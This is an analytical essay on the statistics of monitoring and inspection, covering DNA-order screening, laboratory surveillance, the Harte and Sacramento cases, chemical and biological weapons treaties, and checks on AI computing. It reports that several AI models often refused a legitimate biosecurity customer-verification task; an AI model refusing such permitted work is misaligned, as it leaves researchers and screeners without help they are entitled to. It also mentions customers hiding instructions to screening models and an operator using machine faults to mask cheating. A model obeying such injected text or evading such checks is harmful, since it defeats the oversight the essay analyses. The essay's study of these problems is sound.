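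If investigators missed 30% of the dangerous laboratories among their alarms, they would find about six of the nine, and the whole system would catch 63% of targets instead of 90%. The 30% is only an illustration, because the experiments involve images that people judge in seconds, whereas a 20-hour investigation follows a procedure and leaves a file that someone else can read. The effect probably matters most for the quick first look that saves so much staff time.

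### Checking the customers who order dangerous DNA

DNA companies have a much lighter workload. The software that compares orders with dangerous sequences is cheap, and some of it is free. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that paying skilled people to review the flagged orders costs more. Many respondents to the US government's request for comments on its screening guidance also named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. *AI to screen DNA orders* (Acelas) cites a 2015 estimate that companies spend 87% of their screening time following up flagged orders with customers.

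Checking a flagged order costs £0.53 for the sequence and £73 for the customer. These figures come from a British cost study cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). Baum and colleagues expected fewer than 100 first denials a day worldwide. At £73 each, checking those customers would cost at most about £2.7 million a year, a small sum for an industry that sold $1.6 billion of DNA in the United States alone in 2024.

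The £73 doesn't include what the customer loses. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that they often didn't know which sequences a company would flag or what documents would clear an order, and that this delayed their work.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of the checking. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and gave each a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. Five language models then had to check whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether the institution did biological research, whether the e-mail address belonged to the institution, whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list, and whether the customer had published related work. Each model did this once with web search alone and once with extra tools, such as a sanctions database. Two of the paper's authors did the same checks by hand.

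| | Best AI set-up (Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to flag a concern | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| All tests passed, including quality of sources | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The ten-point lead in the second row comes from how well the model chose and reported its sources. The model and the people were practically level on the most important decision, whether something about the customer was a concern. The comparison also favours the models, because the team refined the models' instructions over many rounds and gave the people no special training. However, all five models date from before November 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The team had to leave out several other models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

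### How far AI review removes the limit

Only $0.10 of the $1.18 per customer paid for the AI. The other $1.08 paid for a person to read its report and decide whether to ship the order. Better or cheaper models can therefore save little more money unless companies let them decide, which Acelas and colleagues advise against. The person spends just over a minute on each report, and nearly all the reports concern innocent customers. People tend to miss rare targets under these conditions.

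Watching ten times as many units would cancel most of a twelvefold saving, and the saving applies only to reading. Suppose investigators spend 20 hours on each flagged laboratory, 15 reading records and 5 on interviews and a visit. If AI cut the reading time twelvefold, the agency would need 35 investigators instead of 111 for a million units, and about 3,500 for a hundred million. Even if the reading took no time, it would need 28 for a million units and about 2,800 for a hundred million.

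AI review can also fail when there is little public information about a customer. Every customer in the study had some public record, because the team found them through publications, patents or news reports. Students, technicians and staff of secretive start-ups often have none. The paper warns that such customers, and researchers in poorer countries, may face longer checks or more suspicion. The same would apply to a small laboratory that has published nothing, whether it is hiding a weapon or has only just opened.

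Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In a small additional test, Acelas and colleagues gave them a fictitious company with a name and web address close to those of a real Belgian biotechnology firm. Eight of the ten set-ups accepted it, mostly because they found accurate information about the real firm and attributed it to the fake one. Asking a second model would seldom have helped. Acelas and colleagues also warn that customers could hide instructions to the model in the text they submit.

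Shared mistakes matter more when one system reviews everything. Suppose nine laboratories are dangerous, and each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of dangerous laboratories. If a different investigator reviews each one and their errors are independent, the chance that all nine are cleared is one in a billion. If one model reviews all nine and they share a feature that causes it to make mistakes, the chance could be as high as 10%. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but the risk of missing all nine is serious only with the single model. In one respect, a model may be more reliable than a person. If it judges each case separately, a long run of innocent cases won't make it more likely to miss a dangerous one.

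If reviewing alarms takes less work, people may raise more of them. The members of Congress who wrote to FinCEN wanted banks to use more AI, but Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in suspicious activity reports, with more noise and no assurance that the reports will be more useful to law enforcement. A bank can use AI to write a report in minutes, but a detective still has to interview people when a report is worth acting on.

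## What it takes to confirm a suspicion

An agency can spare most innocent laboratories an interview or a visit if cheaper checks clear most of the alarms first. Suppose a second check covers each flagged laboratory's purchases and a third covers its shipping records. Like the first, each catches 90% of dangerous laboratories and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Only laboratories flagged by one check go on to the next.

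| Checks failed | Dangerous laboratories left | Harmless laboratories left | Precision | Dangerous laboratories missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 2.7 |

After three checks, nearly every remaining alarm is real, and the third check covers only about 108 laboratories. But a dangerous laboratory stays on the list only if every check flags it, so the detection rate after k checks is 0.9^k, and three checks miss nearly three of the ten dangerous laboratories.

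The agency can lose fewer of the dangerous projects by requiring less evidence to keep a project under suspicion in the later checks. If the scores follow the bell curves, a check that catches 90% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1% can be adjusted to catch 99% with a rate of 10%. Leaving the first check unchanged and using the new setting for the next two would keep 8.8 of the ten dangerous projects, but it would leave 100 false alarms instead of one.

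If the errors of each check were independent, the number of units would hardly matter. Among a hundred million units, the first check raises a million false alarms, of which 100 would remain after the third check and one after a fourth. A hundredfold increase in units would therefore require only one more check, which would miss an average of 0.7 dangerous projects. So it matters a great deal whether the errors are independent.

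### When the same laboratories fail every check

Different remote checks probably don't make independent errors. Innocent laboratories that fail one check, such as vaccine laboratories, tend to fail other remote checks as well as repeats of the same one, because their purchases and shipping records both resemble those of a weapons laboratory. Suppose a first check falsely flags 10,000 laboratories, and a second has a 1% false alarm rate. If the checks' errors were independent, 100 false alarms would remain. If a tenth of the 10,000 fail every remote check, 1,090 remain, which are those 1,000 plus 1% of the other 9,000.

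A third check lowers precision slightly, from 0.74% to 0.72%, because it clears 89 more harmless laboratories but also loses almost one dangerous project. Each further check loses a tenth of the remaining dangerous projects and clears almost no harmless laboratories. Even if only 1% of the falsely flagged laboratories failed every check, about 100 would remain flagged after any number of checks, and after three they would outnumber the remaining dangerous projects by 14 to 1.

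Misses can also be correlated, in which case requiring several checks to agree loses fewer dangerous laboratories. If one dangerous laboratory in ten is hidden well enough to pass every remote check and the other nine fail them all, the agency keeps all nine under suspicion, but no further remote check will find the tenth.

To clear the remaining thousand, the agency needs evidence that differs between a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. Sometimes a document is enough, such as the proof of permission that SecureDNA lets approved customers attach to an order. More often, the agency needs to know what is in the freezer, what the notebooks record and whether the staff can explain their work. Someone has to go inside to check these things unless the laboratory can show them in a way that reveals less than a visit would.

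### Tea leaves in Kansas

In 2012, sheriff's deputies in Johnson County, Kansas, searched a family's home because of two weak tests. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set out the facts in *Harte v. Board of Commissioners of the County of Johnson, Kansas* (2017). A Missouri state trooper used to sit outside a shop that sold indoor gardening equipment, sometimes for three or four hours a day, and write down who came. In August 2011 he saw Robert Harte leave with his children and a small bag. Harte was growing tomatoes in the basement with his 13-year-old son.

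The trooper sent Harte's name to the sheriff's office the following March. Deputies went through the family's rubbish three times in April. The first time, they found wet green leaves and did not consider them suspicious. The next two times, they tested similar leaves with a chemical kit and reported that both tests were positive for marijuana, although the leaves were tea.

In 2011, several hundred tips from the trooper's list led to 40 indoor marijuana farms and at least one house that contained only tomatoes. If "several hundred" means 200 to 400, there was one farm for every five to ten tips. That rate is thousands of times the base rate in the search for dangerous laboratories, although a single visit with two children was presumably weaker evidence than the average tip.

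The chemical test added little. One of the three appeal judges, Carlos Lucero, cited a study in which it gave false positives 70% of the time, with substances including vanilla, ginger and air. If that rate applied to household rubbish, a positive result would raise the odds of marijuana at most 1.4-fold, and two independent positives would only double them. The true rate may be lower, since the study's figure depends on which substances the testers tried. The Hartes' expert tested four brewed teas with the same kit and got four negatives.

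The two results were not independent either. When the county laboratory later repeated the same kind of test on the leaves from the rubbish, it got two more false positives. Because all four positives came from the same household's tea, they were closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Examining the leaves under a microscope settled the matter, because they looked nothing like marijuana. The kit came with instructions to send a positive sample to a laboratory, and the deputies could have done so before they asked a judge for a warrant. They could also have checked the family's electricity records or looked through the front basement window, where the tomatoes were visible.

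Seven armed deputies arrived at about 7:30 on the morning of April 20, a date that marijuana users celebrate. The sheriff's office had planned a press conference for that day. The deputies found the tomatoes within about 20 minutes but searched for two and a half hours in total, while an armed deputy watched the family on the living-room couch. Before leaving, they suggested that the son was using drugs. The county's searches that day found no marijuana farms.

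The Hartes sued. A federal judge dismissed all their claims in 2015, and the appeals court revived some of them in 2017, though its three judges wrote separate opinions and disagreed about why. A jury then found for the deputies, unpersuaded that they had lied about the field tests. In a second appeal, more than seven years after the search, Judge Carson (2019) wrote for the court in *Harte v. Board of Commissioners of the County of Johnson, Kansas* that the family could also go to trial over how the deputies had carried out the warrant, whether they had looked for evidence of crime in general, and how long they had held the family. Two of the three judges in 2017 had thought that the grounds for the search disappeared once the deputies knew they had found tomatoes. That claim still failed, because one of the two thought the law had been unclear in 2012 and the third judge thought the family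 had dropped the point.

### Sacramento's search for cannabis growers

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), which supplies electricity in and around California's capital, took part in a much larger search. The city allows residents to grow six cannabis plants at home, and in 2017 introduced a fine of $500 for each plant above that. Indoor growing takes a lot of electricity. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to stop the programme, the police asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy users and suspicious patterns in hourly use. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips over about a decade.

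That is about 3,300 tips a year, or 0.5% of customers, which is half the false-alarm rate of the imaginary laboratory monitor. EFF reports that the threshold for suspecting a household fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such use, and one of them had used 3,500 kWh at home the month before.

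Nobody seems to have published the share of tips that were right, but it can be roughly guessed from the fines. CapRadio, the local public radio station, reported in 2022 that the city had issued more than $100 million in fines since 2017. If the average fine was close to the $137,000 that the city first demanded from one landlord, the city fined about 700 properties, which is 2% of the number of tips. The true share could be several times higher or lower, because the fines cover only one city and about half the period, some tips may have named the same house, and the police may never have followed up many of them. Even 2% would be more than twenty times the laboratory monitor's precision, because cannabis growers are much more common than secret weapons projects.

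A tip like this needs a good second check, but the police often barely checked. CapRadio read more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019. Dozens described minimal surveillance of the house, and one described none. Officers listed a security gate, a fence or a "Beware of Dog" sign as evidence. Several applications treated bars on the front windows as typical of cannabis grow houses. When one house had no bars, the officer wrote that growers often leave them off to avoid attention. If both bars and their absence count as suspicious, looking at the windows has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the tip.

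Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, was a plaintiff in a lawsuit against SMUD. EFF's page on the case, *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, includes his account of visits from sheriff's deputies. Two deputies came at about nine in the evening without a warrant. When he refused to let them in, one pushed the door open, moved his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On a later visit, two deputies told him that SMUD had reported his high electricity use, and accused him of growing marijuana. He says that one put a hand over his gun, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. According to EFF, Nguyen has never grown cannabis and uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury.

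A correct detection could also hurt the wrong person. Zuhu Wang, a retired bus driver, rented out a house through a management company. The lease banned drug activity, but his tenant filled the house with cannabis. The check confirmed that the cannabis was there but not that Wang knew about it, and the city fined him. CapRadio reports that the city later agreed to pay Wang $45,000 and his lawyers $650,000, and to give owners a warning and 30 days to fix a violation before fining them.

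Considerable evidence also indicates that SMUD and the police singled out Asian residents. An analyst called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", with "4k" meaning 4,000 kWh a month. Police sent accusing letters only in English and Chinese. EFF says that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on for investigation. Tuccille (2025), in *Sacramento Uses Smart Electric Meters To Spy on Residents*, cites the Sacramento Bee's reporting that Asians made up 18% of the city's residents but received 86% of the penalties between 2017 and 2019. SMUD has denied any wrongdoing.

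Nobody knows how many of the growers were Asian, so the 86% is weaker evidence of bias than the notes and the edited list. It is also poor evidence that most growers were Asian, because if the police follow up mainly the Asian names on a list, most of the growers they catch will be Asian, whoever else is growing cannabis. A biased second check can therefore produce statistics that seem to justify it.

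In November 2025, the Sacramento County Superior Court ordered an end to the programme. It held that regular requests for all customers' data in whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, are "not an ongoing investigation", and that SMUD had therefore broken a state law on the confidentiality of electricity data. The ruling is narrower than EFF wanted, because the court dismissed the claim that the searches violated California's constitution. The legislature could therefore presumably permit them by changing the law. Under the ruling, the police can't use electricity data to screen every customer, but they can still ask for data on a particular house if they already have evidence to support a suspicion.

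### A household that runs AI chips

The same search would have flagged people who run AI chips at home. A home that uses 2,800 kWh a month draws 3.8 kilowatts on average, about enough to run four H100s day and night if each takes a kilowatt including cooling. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 16 chips, which would use about 11,700 kWh a month, well above even the 2014 threshold.

A utility could therefore find such a household, but only as one of many heavy users. Tuccille writes that the Sacramento police often found fish tanks, medical devices and people mining cryptocurrency. Hourly data would help rule out heat pumps, whose load follows the weather, but not cryptocurrency mining, which can draw the same steady load as AI chips.

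Confirming the suspicion would also be more intrusive than it is for cannabis. An officer can recognise several hundred cannabis plants on sight, but can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model, rendering a film or running a chatbot for a small business. To find out, somebody has to examine the programs and data on the machines, which may include the owner's private messages or a client's secrets.

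### The dispute over visits to biological sites

Inspectors face fewer obstacles at a commercial plant than at a home, but in 2001 governments failed to agree even on visits to plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no means of checking that its members comply. After six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites and accept short visits to them, some chosen at random, as well as investigations of suspected violations.

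On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol. It was the only country at that session not to support it, according to an official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His main argument was that inspectors can recognise relevant chemical plants more easily than relevant biological sites. Economics limits the number of plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and because those ingredients are toxic and corrosive, the plants need equipment that an expert can recognise. Inspectors can visit all of these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any site of any size could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands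 of relevant sites, and the list kept changing.

Mahley also argued that visits would endanger secrets about biodefence and commercial production, since even a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market. He said visits would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site. The United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give complete or accurate information.

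The evidence on trade secrets favours the protocol's supporters. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) point out in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that no country would have received more than seven random visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was making about 22,000 inspections a year. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, counts 12 trial visits by other countries, all of which concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. The trial sites included vaccine factories and biodefence laboratories. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had not lost its secrets through inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. American industry experts consulted for a later report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2004) also rejected the idea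 that effective monitoring must give secrets away.

It is less clear whether the visits would have caught anyone. Rosenberg answers that they were meant to raise or remove suspicions that intelligence agencies could then pursue, and to stop a weapons programme from using a declared commercial plant as cover, not to prove violations. She adds that inspectors in Iraq were good at noticing when a site didn't fit its stated purpose, but had more difficulty getting hard proof. The hosts of the trial visits were innocent and cooperative, so such trials can measure the burden of a visit on an honest site but not how often a visit would expose a dishonest one.

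At American insistence, the draft also banned inspectors from taking samples during visits and let the host country control where they went. Such a visit is only a modest improvement on a remote check, because the inspectors see mostly what the host chooses to show them. Mahley was therefore probably right that the visits would seldom have exposed a weapons programme, but his own government had helped to make them weak. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, other participants thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusion and secrecy. At the end of 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

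### From a factory gate to a spare room

A large plant can receive inspectors fairly easily. It has a gate and staff to escort visitors, and inspectors can examine the production tanks without entering the research department. In a one-room laboratory, anyone who looks in the freezer also sees the notebooks, the unpublished results and whatever else is in the room. A two-day visit by four inspectors would be a minor nuisance to a plant with 500 workers, but it would halt work at a three-person start-up. If the laboratory is in a house, the inspection also intrudes on the privacy of the people who live there.

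American law reflects this difference. The FDA routinely inspects drug makers without suspecting them, whereas police normally need a warrant based on probable cause to enter a home. Probable cause has no fixed numerical threshold, but a chance of less than 1% that the suspicion is correct, the most that two correlated remote checks can establish, would surely fall short.

The table shows how many sites the agency would have to enter after two remote checks if a tenth of the falsely flagged units always fail both. The figures are for a case with ten dangerous projects, where inspectors recognise every one they visit.

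| Units watched | Visits if errors are independent | Visits if a tenth always fail | Visits per dangerous project found, if a tenth always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 108 | 1,100 | 136 |
| 10 million | 1,008 | 10,900 | 1,350 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 109,000 | 13,500 |

With a million laboratories, 1,100 visits a year would be about a twentieth of the number the FDA made in 2001, and many would be to companies or university departments that safety inspectors already enter. An agency with a legal right of inspection could manage that. With a hundred million units, the agency would need to make five times as many visits as the FDA did, and many of them would be to homes.

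The share of units that always fail might be smaller among households, since few people have a good reason to keep dangerous viruses at home. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the agency would make about 20,000 visits, or 2,500 for each dangerous project it found.

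## How adversaries respond to monitoring

People who run a weapons project can learn what raises an alarm and change their behaviour to avoid it. Most harmless laboratories have no reason to do the same, just as a granite tile gives off the same radiation however many detectors a port installs. The agency can therefore expect its detection rate to fall while its false-alarm rate stays roughly as measured.

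The detector in the running example catches 90% of dangerous laboratories. If those laboratories lower their scores by one standard deviation, it catches 61%, and if they lower them by two, it catches 24%. The number of false alarms stays at 10,000 in both cases. To catch 90% again after a drop of one standard deviation, the agency would have to accept about 92,000 false alarms.

Past cases can also mislead because they include only the projects that somebody found. Suppose an agency knows of 20 past projects and its detector flags 18 of them, or 90%. If another 20 projects escaped notice, and the detector would have flagged only four of those, its true detection rate was 55% even before anyone adapted.

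A project that must look harmless to avoid detection will usually progress more slowly, with fewer people and worse equipment, and it may fail for that reason. This benefit of monitoring is hard to measure, and detection rates don't include it.

### When an adversary can try again

If a detector catches 90% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. If the first detection ends the effort, the chance of success is 10%, because the first attempt has to go undetected.

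Most cases lie in between. Let d be the detection rate and r the chance that a detection ends the effort, through an arrest or because the person gives up. Someone with no limit on attempts then succeeds with probability

(1 − d) / (1 − d + d × r)

| Chance that a detection ends the effort | Success within ten attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 46% | 53% |
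| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Preventing adversaries from trying again once they are detected helps about as much as a far better detector. If detection has no consequences, the agency would need to detect 99% of attempts to hold the chance that at least one of ten succeeds to about 10%.

But false alarms make it hard to punish the people a monitor flags. By the SecureDNA team's figures, perhaps one denied DNA order in 19,700 would be malicious, so a company can refuse the order but the police can't arrest the customer. The Tumbler Ridge user had one ChatGPT account banned but had also opened a second. Keeping records of refusals helps, because a customer refused by several companies is more suspicious than one refused once.

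Independence is also a strong assumption. Ten attempts are no better than one if the detector gives the same result for all of them, but the chance that at least one succeeds may be higher than 65% if the adversary learns from each failure.

Repeated checks can help the agency too. If a project has to pass ten independent checks and a single detection ends it, checks that each have only a 10% chance of detecting it will still stop it 65% of the time.

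### Random inspections and the theory of deterrence

A project can lower its suspicion score, but it can't lower its chance of selection in a random draw. Suppose inspectors visit a share s of all sites each year, chosen afresh at random, and recognise a violation with probability d. A violator escapes one year with probability 1 − s × d, so

chance of detection within n years = 1 − (1 − s × d)^n

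If inspectors visit 5% of sites each year and recognize a violation 90% of the time, they have about a 21% chance of finding a given violator within five years and about a 37% chance within ten. If there are ten violators, the chance of finding at least one within five years is 90%, which could be enough to reveal that people are breaking the rules.

Inspecting every site in turn would raise the five-year figure slightly, to 22.5%, but operators who had just been inspected would know they were safe from inspection until the next round. Random inspection is also expensive. For a million laboratories, inspecting 5% a year means 50,000 visits, more than twice as many as the US Food and Drug Administration made in 2001.

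The main purpose of monitoring is often deterrence, which mathematicians study using *inspection games*. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side chooses when to cheat. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two years, and a violator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected. The inspector should then inspect in the first year with a probability of only one third, because after the inspection is used, the violator can cheat safely.

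In the 1960s Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing the odds of inspection in advance and sticking to them, since an opponent who expects to lose by cheating will comply. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty later applied the theory to accounts of nuclear material and other measurements with errors, where false alarms also do harm.

In the simplest version, inspection deters when

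chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

At a 21% chance of detection, the penalty has to be about five times the gain to deter violations. If the penalty is only twice the gain, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection, which would mean visiting about 14% of sites every year for five years. The formula also assumes that inspectors never punish the innocent. If they sometimes do, deterrence depends on how much more likely a violator is to be punished than an honest owner.

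### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both random and targeted inspections. Its 193 member states declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits some of them each year. In 2024 it inspected 200 industrial sites in 2,223 inspector days, or about 11 per site (OPCW, 2025). It inspected another 200 in 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

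In past years roughly 5,000 declared sites have been open to inspection, and an average site has about a 4% chance of a visit in any year. If inspectors recognised 90% of violations at the sites they visited, they would catch a given violator within five years about 17% of the time. The actual chance varies by plant because the OPCW more often inspects those that handle more dangerous chemicals.

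The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) pointed out that the higher number would only restore the level from before the pandemic. It would raise the chance of inspection within five years to about 20%. In March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs, security problems and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan. By November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Announcing the odds of inspection does not deter adversaries if the odds are low, and adversaries can read about the budget shortfall in public sources.

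These routine visits cover only declared sites, but the treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. No state has demanded one. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general described the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war as a serious concern, but said that the organization's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

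The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations that nobody knows about. It did not deter Syria's former government, which the OPCW has concluded withheld information on the extent of its chemical weapons programme. A government that requests an inspection must publicly accuse another and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, so fear of a false alarm probably discourages requests.

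In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose that under an AI treaty, anomalies in monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically. No state would then have to accuse another, but the inspectors' workload would depend on the false-alarm rate. If the treaty covered 20,000 AI sites and 1% of them raised a false alarm each year, inspectors would make 200 needless visits a year, as many as the OPCW makes to chemical plants.

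### How many DNA companies have to screen?

Someone whose DNA order is refused can try another company. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a model of this behaviour that its authors built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. The model follows one attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability:

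1. Fear of the consequences or the police may stop the attacker before any order.
2. The attacker chooses a company. The order succeeds if the company doesn't screen, whether the attacker knew this or was lucky, or if its screening fails.
3. A company that catches the order may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who is neither arrested nor discouraged can try again.

In this model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, and going from 10% to 20% of companies makes no meaningful difference. The benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of companies screen. The essay sets a goal of 80% but calls it "more of a target than a threshold", since 75% would also be much better than 30%.

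A simpler version shows why the curve bends. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at companies that use it, and attackers try companies at random until they succeed or a detection stops them. The formula for unlimited attempts then applies, with d equal to 0.9 times the share of companies that screen.

| Companies that screen | Attackers stopped if a detection ends 20% of efforts | Attackers stopped if a detection ends 50% of efforts | Attackers stopped if they know who doesn't screen |
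|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| 80% | 34% | 56% | 0% |
| 100% | 64% | 82% | 64% or 82% |

The last column shows how much depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing a list of companies that screen, and prefers national laws, which force an attacker to assume that any company in the country may be screening. Withholding the list conflicts with another way of spreading screening. If research funders require scientists to buy only from companies that screen, as US policy did in 2024, scientists need to know which companies those are.

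IFP supports its argument with car theft. In the 1980s and 1990s, American drivers began to fit LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that led police to stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars carried one, but thieves couldn't tell which, and thefts fell sharply in cities that had LoJack. One likely reason that 2% was enough for cars, when 20% does so little for DNA, is that car thieves steal repeatedly. A thief who takes 50 cars a year would have a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, which could lead the police to the whole operation. An attacker who needs only one successful order faces much less risk at the same coverage, and a refused order doesn't lead the police to anyone unless the company reports it. The comparison therefore supports hiding which companies screen, but it is little help in estimating how many need to.

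RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) also models repeated attempts. Its naive attackers order from a random company, while informed ones look for a supplier that doesn't screen and then try other routes in turn. Each route carries some risk that the plan fails, and attackers who run out of routes give up. RAND estimates that a law requiring all companies in the EU to screen would bring average net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion for a rule covering only EU-funded research and €193 million for voluntary guidance.

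In RAND's model too, benefits grow faster than coverage. Near its central estimate for the mandatory law, a 1% rise in compliance raises the benefits by 1.4%. But the benefits are nearly proportional to the assumed yearly probability that people cause a large outbreak, which nobody knows. RAND puts the benefits of mandatory screening at six times the costs, so if that probability were ten times lower, the law would probably cost slightly more than it saved.

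The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it looks. The IFP essay was written by people who work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped to pay for RAND's study. Both models rely on judgements about how attackers behave, because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

The IFP model also measures coverage differently from the RAND model, counting companies rather than orders. If the biggest companies screen and many small ones don't, most orders could be screened even though most companies screen none. An attacker who ordered where most customers do would then probably be screened, but one who searched among companies might not be.

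### People who don't mind getting caught

Deterrence requires a penalty that the violator cares about. For someone who expects to die in the attack, or who thinks it is worth going to prison for, the penalty is close to zero, so the inequality fails even if detection is certain.

Such a person still wants to succeed, so a high chance of failure may make the plan less attractive. But someone who cares only about success will probably try again after a refusal, which moves them from the 50% column of the table towards the 20% column. With 80% of companies screening, the share of attackers stopped then falls from 56% to 34%. Partial coverage works worst against the most determined people, unless the police act on the first refusal. Governments and companies have more to lose from exposure, and inspection games describe them better.

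### When a failed check might be a fault

In January 2026, OPCW inspectors travelled to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Experts from the former government's programme had told them about the cylinders the previous August, but the visit had to wait until it was safe. When the inspectors arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syria's new authorities, who have otherwise worked with the OPCW, said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that they were reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Whoever removed them may have been hiding evidence or just clearing out old metal.

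Checks on AI computing could produce ambiguous results every day. In one proposed design, a data centre records the traffic of its machines and gives inspectors only digital fingerprints of the records. The inspectors pick some records at random, and secure computers at the site rerun the work to see whether it matches them. If cheating affects 1 job in 1,000, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one affected job, however many jobs the data centre runs.

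But machines at honest sites make errors too. A stray particle can flip a bit, chips can add numbers in a different order, and the checking software can misclassify an unusual case. If such faults affect 1 job in 1,000, then 3,000 checks will produce about three failures at an honest site. A second rerun can show whether the error was in the original record or the first rerun, but not whether an error in the original was deliberate.

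A violator could use ordinary faults as cover. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 fail through ordinary faults, and cheating adds one more failure a day. After 100 days, they would expect 1,000 failures from faults alone and see about 1,100. If they know the normal fault rate exactly, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations, which is strong evidence of cheating. If they know the rate only to within 10%, faults alone could account for all 1,100, and the excess will never rise above one standard deviation, however long they watch. Treating every failure as cheating would be no better, because honest operators would face about 10 false accusations a day and would soon leave the agreement.

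Calibration before the agreement starts could solve much of this problem. To learn the fault rate to within 1%, the two sides would need to observe about 10,000 faults, which takes 10 million checks. The separation after 100 days would then be 3.0 standard deviations, almost as large as if they knew the fault rate exactly. They could also record what each common fault looks like. Having a team try to cheat during calibration would give a more realistic detection rate than past cases do, although only for the tricks the team thought of.

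The measured fault rate would need updating as chips and software changed. An operator that planned to cheat would want the agreed rate to be high, so neither side should control the trial alone. The agreement could set a ceiling on faults and give inspectors access to more records at any site that exceeded it, whatever the cause. Inspectors could then investigate without first proving intent, and operators would have a reason to keep their machines reliable.

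## Ways to reduce false alarms without searching more rooms

Two remote checks left about 1,100 of the million laboratories for inspectors to visit. Roughly 1,000 of those do legitimate work that looks like weapons work from outside, so further remote checks would not clear them. But an agency can reduce false alarms in other ways. It can collect evidence where that evidence is strongest, decide in advance who has permission, or have machines block dangerous jobs. It can also test people in a way that reveals less about them, and make better use of tips.

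### Watching the supplier instead of the laboratory

An agency learns almost nothing when a laboratory buys pipettes, because nearly every biology laboratory buys them. The purchase has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A DNA order is much better evidence because it contains the customer's name and the exact sequence, which might be a fragment of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein. SecureDNA would have denied 0.41% of the real sequences in its 2024 test. If it also denies 90% of dangerous sequences, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 220.

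That ratio applies to a single sequence, and a laboratory that orders 100 sequences a year has 100 chances to raise a false alarm. But the denials cluster among customers who order many variants of one gene, so most laboratories would probably never receive one.

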